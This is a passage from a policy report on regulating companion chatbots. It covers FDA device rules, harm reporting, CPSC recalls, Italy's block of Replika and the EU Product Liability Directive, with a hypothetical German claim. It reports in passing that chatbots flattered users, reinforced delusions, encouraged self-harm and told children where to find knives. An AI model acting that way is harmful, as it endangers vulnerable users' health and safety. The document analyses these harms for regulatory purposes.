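In May 2026 the Brookings Institution, a think tank, published *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026), which proposes regulating companion chatbots under rules similar to those for medical devices, whatever their makers claim. Bernstein argues that regulators should look at a product's impact on health instead of its maker's intent. Companion chatbots are not medical products, but they can contribute to self-harm, dependence and loneliness, and loneliness is bad for physical health.

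Bernstein would require a company to show, before launch, that its chatbot stays within guardrails, does not encourage excessive use and does not displace human relationships. After launch, the company would have to report harmful effects and changes in how people use the chatbot, such as in the hours they spend on it. A regulator would also have the power to recall chatbots already on the market.

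The three things a company would have to show vary greatly in difficulty. Test conversations can reveal whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. Operators can measure hours of use, though someone has to decide how many are too many. Whether a chatbot displaces relationships is much harder to test before launch. Suppose that 10% of people would become seriously isolated over a year without a companion chatbot and 12% would with one. A trial would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The operator would probably replace the model before the trial ended.

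Bernstein believes her approach would not require expanding the FDA's authority, only the range of software that regulators cover. That seems optimistic, because the word "intended" is in the statute, which Congress would probably have to amend. She leaves open whether the FDA, the FTC or a new body should be in charge. Her proposal also leaves out the use of AI assistants for therapy, so it might not help Ben.

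### Cost, delay and lost access

Several executives of small companies told the November meeting that they already find the FDA's process slow and expensive. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly designed rules could delay useful products and discourage investment. Businesses have an interest in saying so, but a review that costs millions of dollars would be easier for OpenAI to afford than for a start-up. Zuckerman, who wants stricter rules, doubts that an understaffed FDA could keep track of products that change constantly.

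Bernstein disputes the charge that requiring approval amounts to a ban. She notes that more than a third of drug applications first get a letter listing their deficiencies, and that most companies that resubmit eventually succeed. This is a fair answer to that charge, but it doesn't resolve the problem of delay, because a company that has to resubmit waits even longer.

The most important objection is the loss of access. According to the FDA's briefing, 57.8 million American adults have a diagnosed mental illness, and many of them do not get consistent treatment. Bernstein herself cites a study of students who used Replika, 3% of whom said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. These are users' own reports, and nobody knows what would have happened without the app. Still, if even some of the reports are right, taking companions away until their makers complete a trial could cause deaths as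 well as prevent them.

At the proposal's launch, law professor Sara Gerke accepted that chatbots may help some people, but objected that nobody has assessed them for safety or effectiveness (Brookings' *AI Companion Bots as a Public Health Issue* (2026)). Her objection is a strong reason to require evidence from a company that sells a chatbot as a treatment, but a weaker reason to keep every chatbot off the market until the evidence exists, because without one Ben may get no help at all.

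Approval can also make it harder for injured people to sue. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, warned the FDA's panel that companies could use an authorisation to avoid liability. The amount of protection depends on how the device reached the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks most state-law claims that a device should have had a different design or warning. A 510(k) clearance gives a company much less protection. If Congress extended premarket approval to chatbots, it would need to specify that families can still sue.

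### Agreeing on updates in advance

A maker normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a significant change to a device, which would be unworkable for a chatbot that changes every few weeks. The FDA's partial solution is a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes the changes it expects to make, the limits on each change and the tests a new version must pass. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without applying again.

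The plan for Ana's app might let the maker retrain the model to recognise more of the ways people express suicidal thoughts. Each new version would have to recognise the crisis in all 3,000 simulated crisis conversations, and it could not needlessly send more people to a crisis line than the old version did. If missed cases rose after release, the maker would have to restore the old version and tell the FDA. The maker would have to submit a new application for the app to treat teenagers or a second illness.

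The tests in such a plan can only catch problems that someone has thought of, so the plan might have let through the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. But a plan can also limit the kinds of change a company may make without a review. If it had covered only small adjustments to the existing training method, OpenAI would have had to ask for a review to add the new score based on users' thumbs-up clicks.

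If a device maker rents its model from a developer, the developer may also change the model without asking. The maker can stay on the old version until the new one passes, provided the developer keeps the old one available. The FDA's discussion paper suggests that developers could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about their models. This would help reviewers, but the information would be of little use if the developer stopped updating it.

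### When a maker has to report harm

A device maker must normally report to the FDA within 30 days of learning of information that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. The limit is five working days if the maker has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public, or if the FDA has asked for faster reports. Doctors and patients can report problems voluntarily.

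The rules make it easier for a company to report harm honestly, because a report does not count as an admission that the device was at fault. They are less suited to psychological harm, because they define a serious injury as one that threatens life, does permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. A suicide attempt would often qualify, a stay in a psychiatric ward might, and a broken marriage or a lost job would not.

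### How reports become a warning

One report seldom proves anything, but a large collection can show that something unusual is happening. Suppose a regulator has received 200 reports about one chatbot service, 40 of which concern self-harm. It has 2,000 reports about all other services, and 100 of those concern self-harm. The proportional reporting ratio compares the two shares:

(40 ÷ 200) ÷ (100 ÷ 2,000) = 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4

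The share of reports that involve self-harm is four times as high for this service as for the others. This example easily meets the three criteria that drug-safety specialists often use to decide when to look more closely: the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and a statistical test suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation.

The ratio takes no account of how many people use each service, so it does not show that this one is four times as dangerous. If this service has 10 million users and the others have 20 million between them, it had four self-harm reports per million users and the others had five, which makes it look slightly safer by that measure.

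Publicity can produce a signal too. The regulator might have had only 170 reports about the service, including 10 about self-harm, until news of a lawsuit prompted 30 more people to report old cases of self-harm. The ratio before the lawsuit would have been about 1.2. Unrelated complaints can also hide a signal. If another 1,000 users complained about lost chat histories, self-harm would account for 40 of 1,200 reports and the ratio would fall to about 0.7, even though the service would be no safer.

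Many harms are never reported to the regulator, for example because the family doesn't know about the chatbot or because the user still believes what it said.

A high ratio is therefore a reason to investigate. The regulator could ask the operator for the number of users, the conversations and the model versions involved. The timing of reports might also help. If self-harm reports rise from two a week to nine in the week after an update, a change in the number of users is unlikely to explain the increase.

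The FDA's experience with AI devices suggests that the content of reports needs as much attention as their number. In *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues reviewed 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have played a part in 108 of them. Another 148, about a third of the total, contained too little information to tell. *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) covers the reports on about 950 AI devices and concludes that the reporting system is inadequate for assessing their safety. The system was developed around products that break, but a chatbot may be working as its maker built it when it flatters a delusional user for a month.

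### What could apply to ordinary chatbots

Legislators could adopt the duty to report harm without classifying every chatbot as a medical device. Operators above a certain size would have to tell a regulator, within the same 30 days or five working days, about any death or serious injury that their chatbot may have contributed to. California's new complaint system will take reports from the public, but the state's chatbot laws do not require operators to report injuries to it.

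The rule would need to define carefully when an operator must file a report. If operators had to report every user who showed signs of suicidal planning, OpenAI alone would send more than a million reports a week, by its own estimate. That would overwhelm the regulator and expose many people's private conversations. It would make more sense to require an individual report when the operator learns of an actual injury, whether from a relative, a doctor or a lawsuit. The operator could report other cases as totals. Each individual report should identify the model version and confirm that the operator has preserved the conversation, without naming the user. The regulator would also need regular user numbers from every operator to calculate rates of harm. The definition of serious injury should include a hospital stay for psychosis.

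Change plans could also work outside device law. The largest operators could file a list of the tests they will run before changing a safeguard, then publish the results. They would not have to wait for permission, so urgent fixes would not be delayed, but the filed list would make it harder for them to drop an inconvenient test.

Companies that claim their products treat an illness should still need approval before selling them. The FDA would need to enforce that rule against companies that present their chatbots as therapists, or honest companies will keep paying for trials that their competitors avoid.

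### The six questions under medical-device law

1. Who learns of the harm? The maker of a device, which must then tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries. If the product is a general-purpose assistant or a wellness app, nobody has to tell the agency.
2. Who outside examines it? FDA reviewers examine most moderate- and high-risk devices before sale, and the agency can investigate reports afterwards.
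3. Who can order a change? The FDA can refuse to authorise a device and, in serious cases, order a recall.
4. Where can the user complain? To the maker or the FDA. The FDA uses reports to look for dangers and does not settle individual claims.
5. Who pays? The maker pays for the trials and the review. An injured user still has to sue, and premarket approval can block much of the claim.
6. Who can obtain the evidence? The FDA sees the trial data and the injury reports. The public can search an edited database of reports, and an injured person can seek the maker's records through a lawsuit.

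## Recalls and stop orders: US product safety law and Italy's action against Replika

The FDA can order the recall of a faulty pacemaker, but it has no authority over ordinary chatbots. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) handles recalls of most household goods in the United States, from cots to lawnmowers, but its power over a chatbot on a phone is doubtful. In Italy, though, a privacy regulator blocked the companion app Replika in February 2023.

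### How an American recall works

A company that makes, imports or sells a consumer product must tell the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) within 24 hours of getting information that points to a serious danger, even if no one has been hurt. CPSC staff advise businesses, "when in doubt, report", but a company that is unsure may investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days. If a shop returns three heaters with melted switches, for example, the maker normally has two weeks to find out why and then a day to report the defect.

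The staff then assess the danger, and they close many cases without a recall because the defect is not a substantial hazard. Otherwise they usually negotiate a voluntary recall. Under the agency's Fast Track programme, a company that is ready to start a recall within 20 working days can avoid a preliminary finding that its product is hazardous.

If a company refuses, the commissioners can order a recall after a hearing. Under the U.S. Code, they can make the company repair the product, replace it or refund the price, and they must approve its plan. While the case is pending, a court can halt sales for up to 30 days at a time. If the danger is imminent, the CPSC can sue and, without first holding a hearing, order the company to stop distributing the product. It must withdraw that order if the court disagrees that the danger is imminent.

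Members of the public can report dangerous products on SaferProducts.gov. The CPSC sends each report to the maker for comment and normally publishes it about two weeks later. Companies' own reports mostly stay confidential unless the case leads to a formal complaint, a settlement or a public safety finding.

### Is a chatbot a consumer product?

The Consumer Product Safety Act defines a consumer product as "any article, or component part thereof" that a company makes or distributes for consumers. A free chatbot could qualify, because the definition also covers things that people use without buying them. But the word "article" suggests a physical object, and it remains unclear whether software alone counts. *AI-Relevant Regulation*, an online forum post, treats AI systems as consumer products and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic list their models under "Product" on their websites, though this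 label is weak evidence because banks also call their loans products.

The Act is also concerned with death, physical injury and illness. Self-harm would fit, but a broken marriage or a leaked conversation would not.

The CPSC's authority over software is clearer when the software is part of a physical product. Its staff recognised in the *Status Report to the Commission on the Internet of Things* that a connected product could become dangerous through its software updates, connection or data. Software can also help enforce a recall. In 2016, after Samsung recalled the Galaxy Note7 because its battery could catch fire, the company sent an update that stopped the remaining American phones from charging.

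A teddy bear with a chatbot inside is clearly an article. *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (toynews-online.biz, 2026) reports that the consumer group PIRG found AI toys could tell children where to find knives or produce sexually explicit material, and that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's moved to withdraw two of the toys PIRG had tested. But American toy standards mainly address physical dangers such as small parts and magnets. *CHE-US Recalls Magnetic Robot Toys*, a typical CPSC recall notice, offers buyers a refund if they send the company a photo of the toys in the bin. The CPSC would have more trouble showing that a sexual conversation poses a risk of injury.

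Companies can act faster. When PIRG published its tests of a toy bear called Kumma in November 2025, OpenAI cut off the toymaker's access to its models and the toymaker suspended sales. The bear was soon back on sale, running a newer AI model.

California has since banned the manufacture and sale of toys containing companion chatbots until 1 January 2031, according to CalMatters. The ban covers toys for children under 16, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*. Responding to an earlier draft that covered products for under-18s, the Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* objects that the ban only postpones the question of how to make such toys safe. That's true, but four years is long enough to write a safety test that a toy would have to pass.

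### The state of the agency

The CPSC would currently be a weak choice to oversee chatbots. President Trump removed three of its commissioners in May 2025, and the Supreme Court let the removals go ahead while legal challenges continued, according to Consumer Reports, a consumer group. That August, because the commission was about to have too few members to act, another commissioner voted with the acting chairman, Peter Feldman, to give him almost all its powers, and then left. Mondaq's *CPSC notification requirements recalls and recent enforcement actions* notes that no court had ruled on whether this was legal. Two new members restored the quorum on 8 September 2026 (CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026)).

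The administration's 2027 budget proposes moving the CPSC's work into the health department. It would leave 459 staff, 14% fewer than in 2025, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *139 Stakeholders Urge Congress to Protect the Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026). Former employees fear that the agency is weaker than ever (Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* (2026)). In October, however, the CPSC publicised a report by its inspector general crediting the leadership with better management. Both assessments could be right, since a well-run agency can still be understaffed. Inspectors of heaters and cots are also unlikely to have the skills to test chatbots.

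### Italy blocks Replika

On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, known as the Garante, ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. A chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so the order effectively blocked the service. The authority was worried about children and emotionally fragile users. Luka said it excluded minors, but it did not check users' ages at sign-up or later.

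Around the same time, Luka removed erotic roleplay from Replika worldwide. The timing suggests a connection, but the order applied only in Italy and did not require this change. In March Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

In June 2023 the authority agreed to lift the block if Luka met certain conditions, including adding an age check and giving clearer privacy information. Its investigation continued and ended with a €5 million fine, which Garante privacy's *AI* announced on 19 May 2025. The authority concluded that, as of February 2023, Luka had not identified a legal basis for using people's data and had an inadequate privacy policy. The age check Luka had since added still had several flaws, so the authority ordered the company to comply with the law. It also opened a new inquiry into how Luka had trained the model. Luka was already challenging the decision,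 which was dated 10 April 2025 according to EDPB's *AI*, a notice from the board of European privacy regulators.

The block came more than two years before the fine. As a privacy regulator, the authority could impose it quickly because it needed only grounds to believe that Luka was misusing personal data. It did not have to show that Replika was a product, that it was defective or that it had injured anyone. EU privacy law also applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in Europe, and it allows regulators to ban the use of data temporarily or permanently.

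But privacy law deals only indirectly with what a chatbot tells people. If Luka had checked ages properly and had a sound legal basis for using the data, the authority would have had a much weaker case, even if Replika had reinforced an adult's delusions.

People often seem to lack the legal power to stop an AI system. For *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of harm from AI. In about 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms. These results are approximate because they depend on how the models classified each incident. Perez also examined 40 AI laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe and Asia. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping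 a system, and none fully explained when it could start again.

### Four ways to recall a chatbot

A chatbot's operator can change the product for every user at once because the model runs on computers the operator controls, whereas many owners of a recalled toaster never hear about the recall or never respond to it. An order to the operator could take any of four forms.

| Measure | Who could order it | How fast | How to check compliance |
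|---|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier model | A court | About a day, as with GPT-4o in April 2025 | Compare the model in use with the archived version, then repeat the tests it failed |
| Switch off a feature | A court, or a European privacy authority if the feature misuses data | Hours or days, if the feature is separate from the rest | Inspect the operator's settings and try the feature from test accounts |
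| Bar an age group | A court, as Texas has requested for ChatGPT, or a privacy authority if children's data is at risk | About four weeks at Character.AI, which acted voluntarily | Have testers pose as children, and review the age checks |
| Suspend the service | A court, or a privacy authority through a ban on using data | The same day | Try to use the service on the web, in the app and through other companies that rent the model |

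The European Commission can also order temporary measures against the largest online services in urgent cases. That power might apply to ChatGPT, though it is unclear how far the Commission's designation covers ordinary chat.

Restoring an earlier model helps only if that version was safer and the operator kept it, along with the instructions that went with it. It may also undo later improvements. Switching off one feature, such as memory or romantic roleplay, leaves the rest of the service intact, but it won't help if the fault lies in the model itself. A ban on children keeps out only those whom the age checks identify.

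Perez describes how a narrow order can lead to a complete shutdown. On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most capable models, citing national security. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to do it. Full access returned on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the method of evading safeguards that had prompted the order. If a court barred minors from a chatbot whose operator could not tell children from adults, the operator would have to shut out everyone or quickly introduce age checks.

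### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

Some developers, such as Meta with its Llama models, let people download the model itself. Users can then run it on their own computers without an internet connection, alter it, and give copies to other people. The developer can take the file off its website but cannot delete or change the copies, and it doesn't know where they all are. Someone who has removed the safeguards from a copy has no reason to install an update that restores them.

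A regulator could still act against businesses that build on downloadable models. If a companion app runs such a model on its own servers, a court can order the operator to change or suspend the app. App stores could also remove the app, and websites that host the model could remove the file. These measures would protect most casual users, but not someone who already has the file. Checks before release matter more for downloadable models because nobody can fully reverse their release.

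### When withdrawal hurts users

A sudden stop can also do harm. Perez gives the example of an escalator, where pressing the emergency button without good reason can injure riders. When a chatbot stops suddenly, the people most at risk are those who have become attached to it.

In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied how users reacted when Replika lost its erotic roleplay. Users felt that the companion they knew was gone. Those who felt this most strongly were more likely to mourn it and to value the new version less. Much of the evidence comes from Reddit, where upset users are more likely to post than contented ones. The evidence shows that some people grieved, but not how many or whether any became ill.

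OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back for paying users after protests. In February 2026 it retired the model from ChatGPT with about two weeks' notice. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) cites an estimate that the retirement affected 800,000 people. That figure counts people who lost a model they used, many of whom may only have been annoyed. Bye and Kuhlmann object that commentators treated users' distress as proof of delusion instead of asking what they had lost. This is fair, since people can know that a chatbot is software and still miss it. But GPT-4o was also the model that allegedly told Stein-Erik Soelberg that people he knew were trying to kill him, so keeping it available had risks too.

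Rules can cause the same kind of loss on a larger scale. Bye and Kuhlmann report that when China banned companies from designing chatbots to create emotional dependence, major platforms removed their companion features entirely, which cut off millions of users.

Whether a shutdown does more good than harm depends partly on how long the fault would otherwise last. Suppose a flaw in a companion app seriously harms 100 people a month, and closing the app overnight would push 200 attached users into crisis. If the operator could fix the flaw in two weeks, a shutdown would protect about 50 people and harm 200. If the fix took six months, the shutdown would protect 600 and harm the same 200. Switching off only the faulty feature might prevent most of the harm from the flaw and upset far fewer users. Nobody has measured these numbers for a real chatbot, but a regulator would have to estimate them.

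American recall law does not require the CPSC to compare costs and benefits before it acts against a hazardous product. That makes sense for a heater, which people can replace, but it would be a poor rule for companion chatbots. Another part of the law fits chatbots better. When the CPSC reviews a recall plan, it must consider whether the repair changes what the product was meant to do, as the 2023 change to Replika did for many users.

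An operator withdrawing a chatbot carefully would first give users notice and an honest explanation, unless the danger was too urgent to wait. Users could download their conversations and get a refund for any unused subscription. The operator would offer contact with trained people, not just a hotline number in a pop-up message, and would track complaints for several months afterwards. It would also keep a sealed copy of the withdrawn model, since an injured user may need it to prove what went wrong. American recall notices normally state the hazard and the number of known injuries, and chatbot users should get the same information.

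### What should justify an order

A regulator should be able to act before someone dies. Repeated test failures would be good grounds for an order if the danger was serious, as when a chatbot keeps encouraging self-harm. A rise in injury reports after an update could also justify an order, once investigators had ruled out publicity as the cause. An operator that refused to hand over its records should not escape an order for lack of evidence. In each case the regulator should choose the narrowest measure that deals with the danger.

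The operator needs a real chance to appeal, because a mistaken order could ruin a small company and deprive many people of a useful service. The court-ordered halts in American recall law are a good model for urgent cases. The operator would have to obey at once, but the order would expire after 30 days unless the regulator persuaded a judge to extend it. The order should state the evidence against the chatbot and what the operator must show before it can resume the service. Perez points out that the government disclosed no specific national-security finding to support its June 2026 order. Anthropic objected that the method for evading its safeguards was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process that was "transparent,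 fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but a court could hardly review an order without those facts.

Regulators will also be under pressure to act on a single shocking case. About nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 81,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some of them would have talked to it shortly beforehand. One death after a conversation with a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that the product is dangerous to people in general, however disturbing the conversation is.

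A single case should still be enough to open an investigation and make the operator preserve its records. It could also justify a temporary order if testers reproduced the failure or the records showed a fault that affected all users, such as an update that had disabled the crisis filter, because more people would be hurt while the regulator waited for further cases.

### The six questions, for recalls and stop orders

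1. Who learns of the harm? A company that sells a dangerous household product must tell the CPSC within 24 hours. It is unclear whether that duty could ever apply to a chatbot that is only software.
2. Who outside examines it? CPSC staff assess physical products, which include AI toys. In Italy the data protection authority examined how Replika handled data and checked ages.
3. Who can order a change? The CPSC can order recalls of physical products. European privacy authorities can stop a chatbot from using personal data, and courts can order other changes.
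4. Where can the user complain? On SaferProducts.gov about a physical product, or to a data protection authority in Europe about the misuse of personal data.
5. Who pays? The company pays for a repair, replacement or refund. Neither a recall nor a privacy fine compensates someone for an injury.
6. Who can obtain the evidence? Regulators can demand a company's records. The public sees complaints and recall notices, but most companies' reports to the CPSC stay confidential.

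## Europe's new product liability rules and the right to evidence

Harmed users received nothing from Italy's fine against the company behind Replika. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, is better suited to compensating them. From 9 December 2026, it will make software companies strictly liable for injuries caused by defects in their products and let courts order companies to hand over evidence. An EU directive sets out what the laws of the 27 member states must achieve, so an injured person will sue under national law, such as Germany's or Poland's.

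The rules apply to products that companies place on the market from 9 December. The original text said "after 9 December", but a correction brought the start forward by a day, according to the law firm Reed Smith's alert *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software on its own was a product.

### What a claimant can sue over

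The new directive, *Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024), counts software as a product whether it runs on the user's device or on the company's servers. It also covers products that people get for free. European legislators have largely settled whether ChatGPT is a product, a question the families suing OpenAI in California are still arguing over.

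The new rules exempt free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. But a company that builds a commercial companion app on an exempt model is liable for the model's defects.

A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that is required" by law. The court asks what the general public may expect, considering the people the product is meant for and foreseeable misuse, including by children. A company cannot make a dangerous product safe in law just by listing its dangers. OpenAI's argument that its terms of use prohibited what Adam Raine did would therefore be even weaker in Europe. But releasing a safer version later does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

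The directive covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health", which means an illness that a doctor can certify and that might need treatment. The law firm Covington (2025) expects more claims as a result. Someone who is heartbroken, but not ill, after an update changes a companion chatbot's personality has no claim. The directive also excludes discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses, such as the cost of bad tax advice, though other laws may cover them.

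### Whom to sue when the operator is abroad

The claimant can sue the operator as the manufacturer. If the operator rents its model and a fault in the model made the app defective, she can also sue the model's developer, and a court can make either of them pay the full amount. The developer has a defence if the fault lies in the operator's design or instructions. It would probably use that defence if its model behaved badly only because the operator had instructed it to play a jealous girlfriend.

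If the operator is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the operator's authorised representative in the EU. These roles come from trade in physical goods, and an American company that lets Germans sign up on its website may have neither. In that case, the claimant can sue a "fulfilment service provider". This is a firm that does at least two of storing, packing, addressing and dispatching the product, a definition that hardly fits software.

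An app store might be more useful to the claimant. A distributor can be liable if it fails to name a responsible company in the EU within a month of her request. Courts have not yet decided whether an app store counts as a distributor. She can still sue the foreign operator, but she may struggle to collect the money if the operator has no assets in Europe.

### Responsibility for later updates

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it had put the product on the market. The new directive removes this defence for defects that come from software, an update or a missing safety update, as long as the manufacturer still controls the product. The ability to supply updates counts as control, so an operator that runs a chatbot on its own servers always has control. A change like OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made its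 replies flattering, would fall under this rule.

According to the notes to the German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), if the manufacturer still controlled the product when the injury happened, the court applies the safety standards of that day. An operator could not defend itself over an injury in 2029 by showing that its chatbot met the standards of 2027.

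### Disclosure and presumptions

Courts in many EU countries have had only limited power to make a defendant disclose evidence. Under the new rules, a claimant who has started a lawsuit can ask for relevant evidence once she has presented "facts and evidence sufficient to support the plausibility of the claim". The court must then order disclosure, but only of what is "necessary and proportionate", and it can restrict who sees trade secrets. It can also make the company compile new records, such as a list of every safety warning a conversation triggered. The company can ask for the claimant's evidence too, which may include her medical records.

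The directive gives no right to evidence before a lawsuit, but a living user can request her own conversations under EU privacy law. After a user's death, German law may give the family access. The Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that a dead girl's parents had inherited access to her Facebook account, and the same reasoning could apply to a chatbot account.

The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but in five situations the court must presume part of her case.

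| Situation | The directive's wording | What the court presumes |
|---|---|---|
| The company withholds evidence that the court told it to produce | It "fails to disclose relevant evidence" | The defect |
| The product breaks a safety law meant to prevent this kind of harm | It "does not comply with mandatory product safety requirements" | The defect |
| The product plainly goes wrong in normal use and causes the harm | "an obvious malfunction of the product during reasonably foreseeable use" | The defect |
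| The product is defective and the injury fits the defect | The damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect in question" | The causal link |
| Proof remains too hard after disclosure, and the claimant shows that the missing point is "likely" | "excessive difficulties, in particular due to technical or scientific complexity" | The defect, the causal link or both |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The last one matters most for chatbots, because the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes her case hard to prove. It will make a large difference in Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced that a fact is true, a stricter standard than the American "more likely than not."

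### A claim in Leipzig

Suppose Lena Vogt, a 29-year-old in Leipzig, joins a companion app in March 2027, soon after an American company launches it. She had mild depression in 2022 and recovered. For seven months she talks to the chatbot several hours a day. It agrees that her colleagues are plotting against her, and tells her that her sister is involved and that a doctor would not understand. In October she enters a psychiatric ward for six weeks, and her doctors diagnose a psychotic illness.

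The diagnosis establishes the damage. Lena does not have to show that anyone at the company was careless. Her conversations, the diagnosis and a psychiatrist's opinion linking the two should make the claim plausible enough for disclosure. She asks for the company's tests of long conversations, the warnings her own messages triggered and any similar complaints.

If the company ignores the court's order, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. Suppose the company obeys, and the records show that its software flagged Lena's messages 40 times and that a June update switched off the safeguard that used to interrupt such conversations. That would be strong evidence of a defect, and she might not need the presumption.

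Causation is harder to prove. She can argue that it should be presumed because psychosis is typical of the harm done by chatbots that reinforce delusions, but the directive's preamble bases that presumption mainly on similar cases, and the research so far consists largely of unverified reports. She would probably need the last presumption in the table, so her psychiatrist would have to show that the chatbot likely caused or worsened the illness, perhaps by pointing out that her symptoms grew sharply after the June update and eased once she lost access to the app.

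The company could try to rebut this by pointing to her earlier depression or a stressful year at work. It could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. But that defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not on what the company knew, and researchers had described chatbots reinforcing delusions well before 2027.

Two arguments from the American cases would fail. A clause capping damages at $100, like the one a Texas mother said Character.AI had invoked, would be void. Nor would the company owe less because Lena's friends failed to notice her decline, an argument similar to the one OpenAI made about the people around Adam Raine. It could owe less if Lena herself was at fault, for instance if she kept using the chatbot after a doctor told her to stop, though a court might excuse that if she was already ill.

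German law would let Lena recover treatment costs, lost earnings and money for pain and suffering. Suppose the treatment cost €30,000, she lost €9,000 in earnings beyond her sick pay, and the court sets €20,000 for pain and suffering. Of the €59,000 total, €30,000 goes to the health insurer that paid for the treatment and €29,000 goes to Lena, or €21,750 if the court finds her 25% at fault. If she had died, close relatives could have claimed funeral costs, lost financial support and a payment for their grief.

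A claimant has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. If she loses, she will normally have to pay the company's legal costs as well as her own. That risk may deter more people than the rules on proof do, and the directive does not change it.

### Can harmful words be a defect?

The company's best argument may be that Lena's complaint is about what the chatbot told her. The directive's preamble states that "Information is not, however, to be considered a product", and gives e-book content as an example. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim by a reader of the Austrian newspaper Krone, who had a toxic reaction after following a column's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The column should have said minutes. The court held that wrong advice did not make a printed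 newspaper a defective product.

Lena can reply that a person writes the words in a newspaper, whereas chatbot software produces its own words when it runs. The preamble lists AI systems as software and says that a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Her reading looks like the better one, because otherwise AI systems would count as products but companies would escape liability for most of the harm a chatbot can do. Her reading fits a complaint about months of reinforced delusions better than one about a single wrong answer on medicine, which is close to the horseradish column.

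The word "likely" is also undefined. If it means more than 50%, statistics like those in the earlier example, where a chatbot accounted for one death in three, would not be enough for the presumption.

It is also unclear which chatbots the new rules cover. ChatGPT was on sale in Europe long before December 2026. An update brings an older product under the new rules if it is a "substantial modification". Unless product safety law sets another test, an update qualifies if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's original risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases the risk or changes the nature of the danger. Lawyers could dispute whether each new model meets this test. Wolf Theiss, another law firm, expects the courts to take some time to clarify the rules (*EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026*, 2026).

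### Which countries are ready

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many will probably be late. By August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. The German parliament passed its law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The law covers apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026).

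If a country misses the deadline, its judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. But an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company, so a Spanish user may have to wait for Spain to pass its own law.

The national laws will also differ a little. Finland does not allow companies the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. The Finnish and Swedish drafts seem to make the last presumption easier to obtain, which may conflict with the directive. Each country decides how much to award for pain and suffering.

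### The proposal that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

The proposal would have helped people harmed by AI in ways that product liability does not cover, such as discrimination by a hiring tool. A court could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system even before a lawsuit. It could also have presumed that a company's fault caused what the AI system produced, or failed to produce.

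Chatbot users lost less than this suggests. Most chatbots are not high-risk systems under EU law, so the early right to evidence would seldom have applied. The presumption would have linked the company's carelessness to the chatbot's reply, but Lena would still have struggled to link the reply to her illness. Disclosure before a lawsuit, extended to ordinary chatbots, is the part most worth reviving, because a family could then find out whether it had a case before risking the costs of losing.

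### What the AI Act offers users

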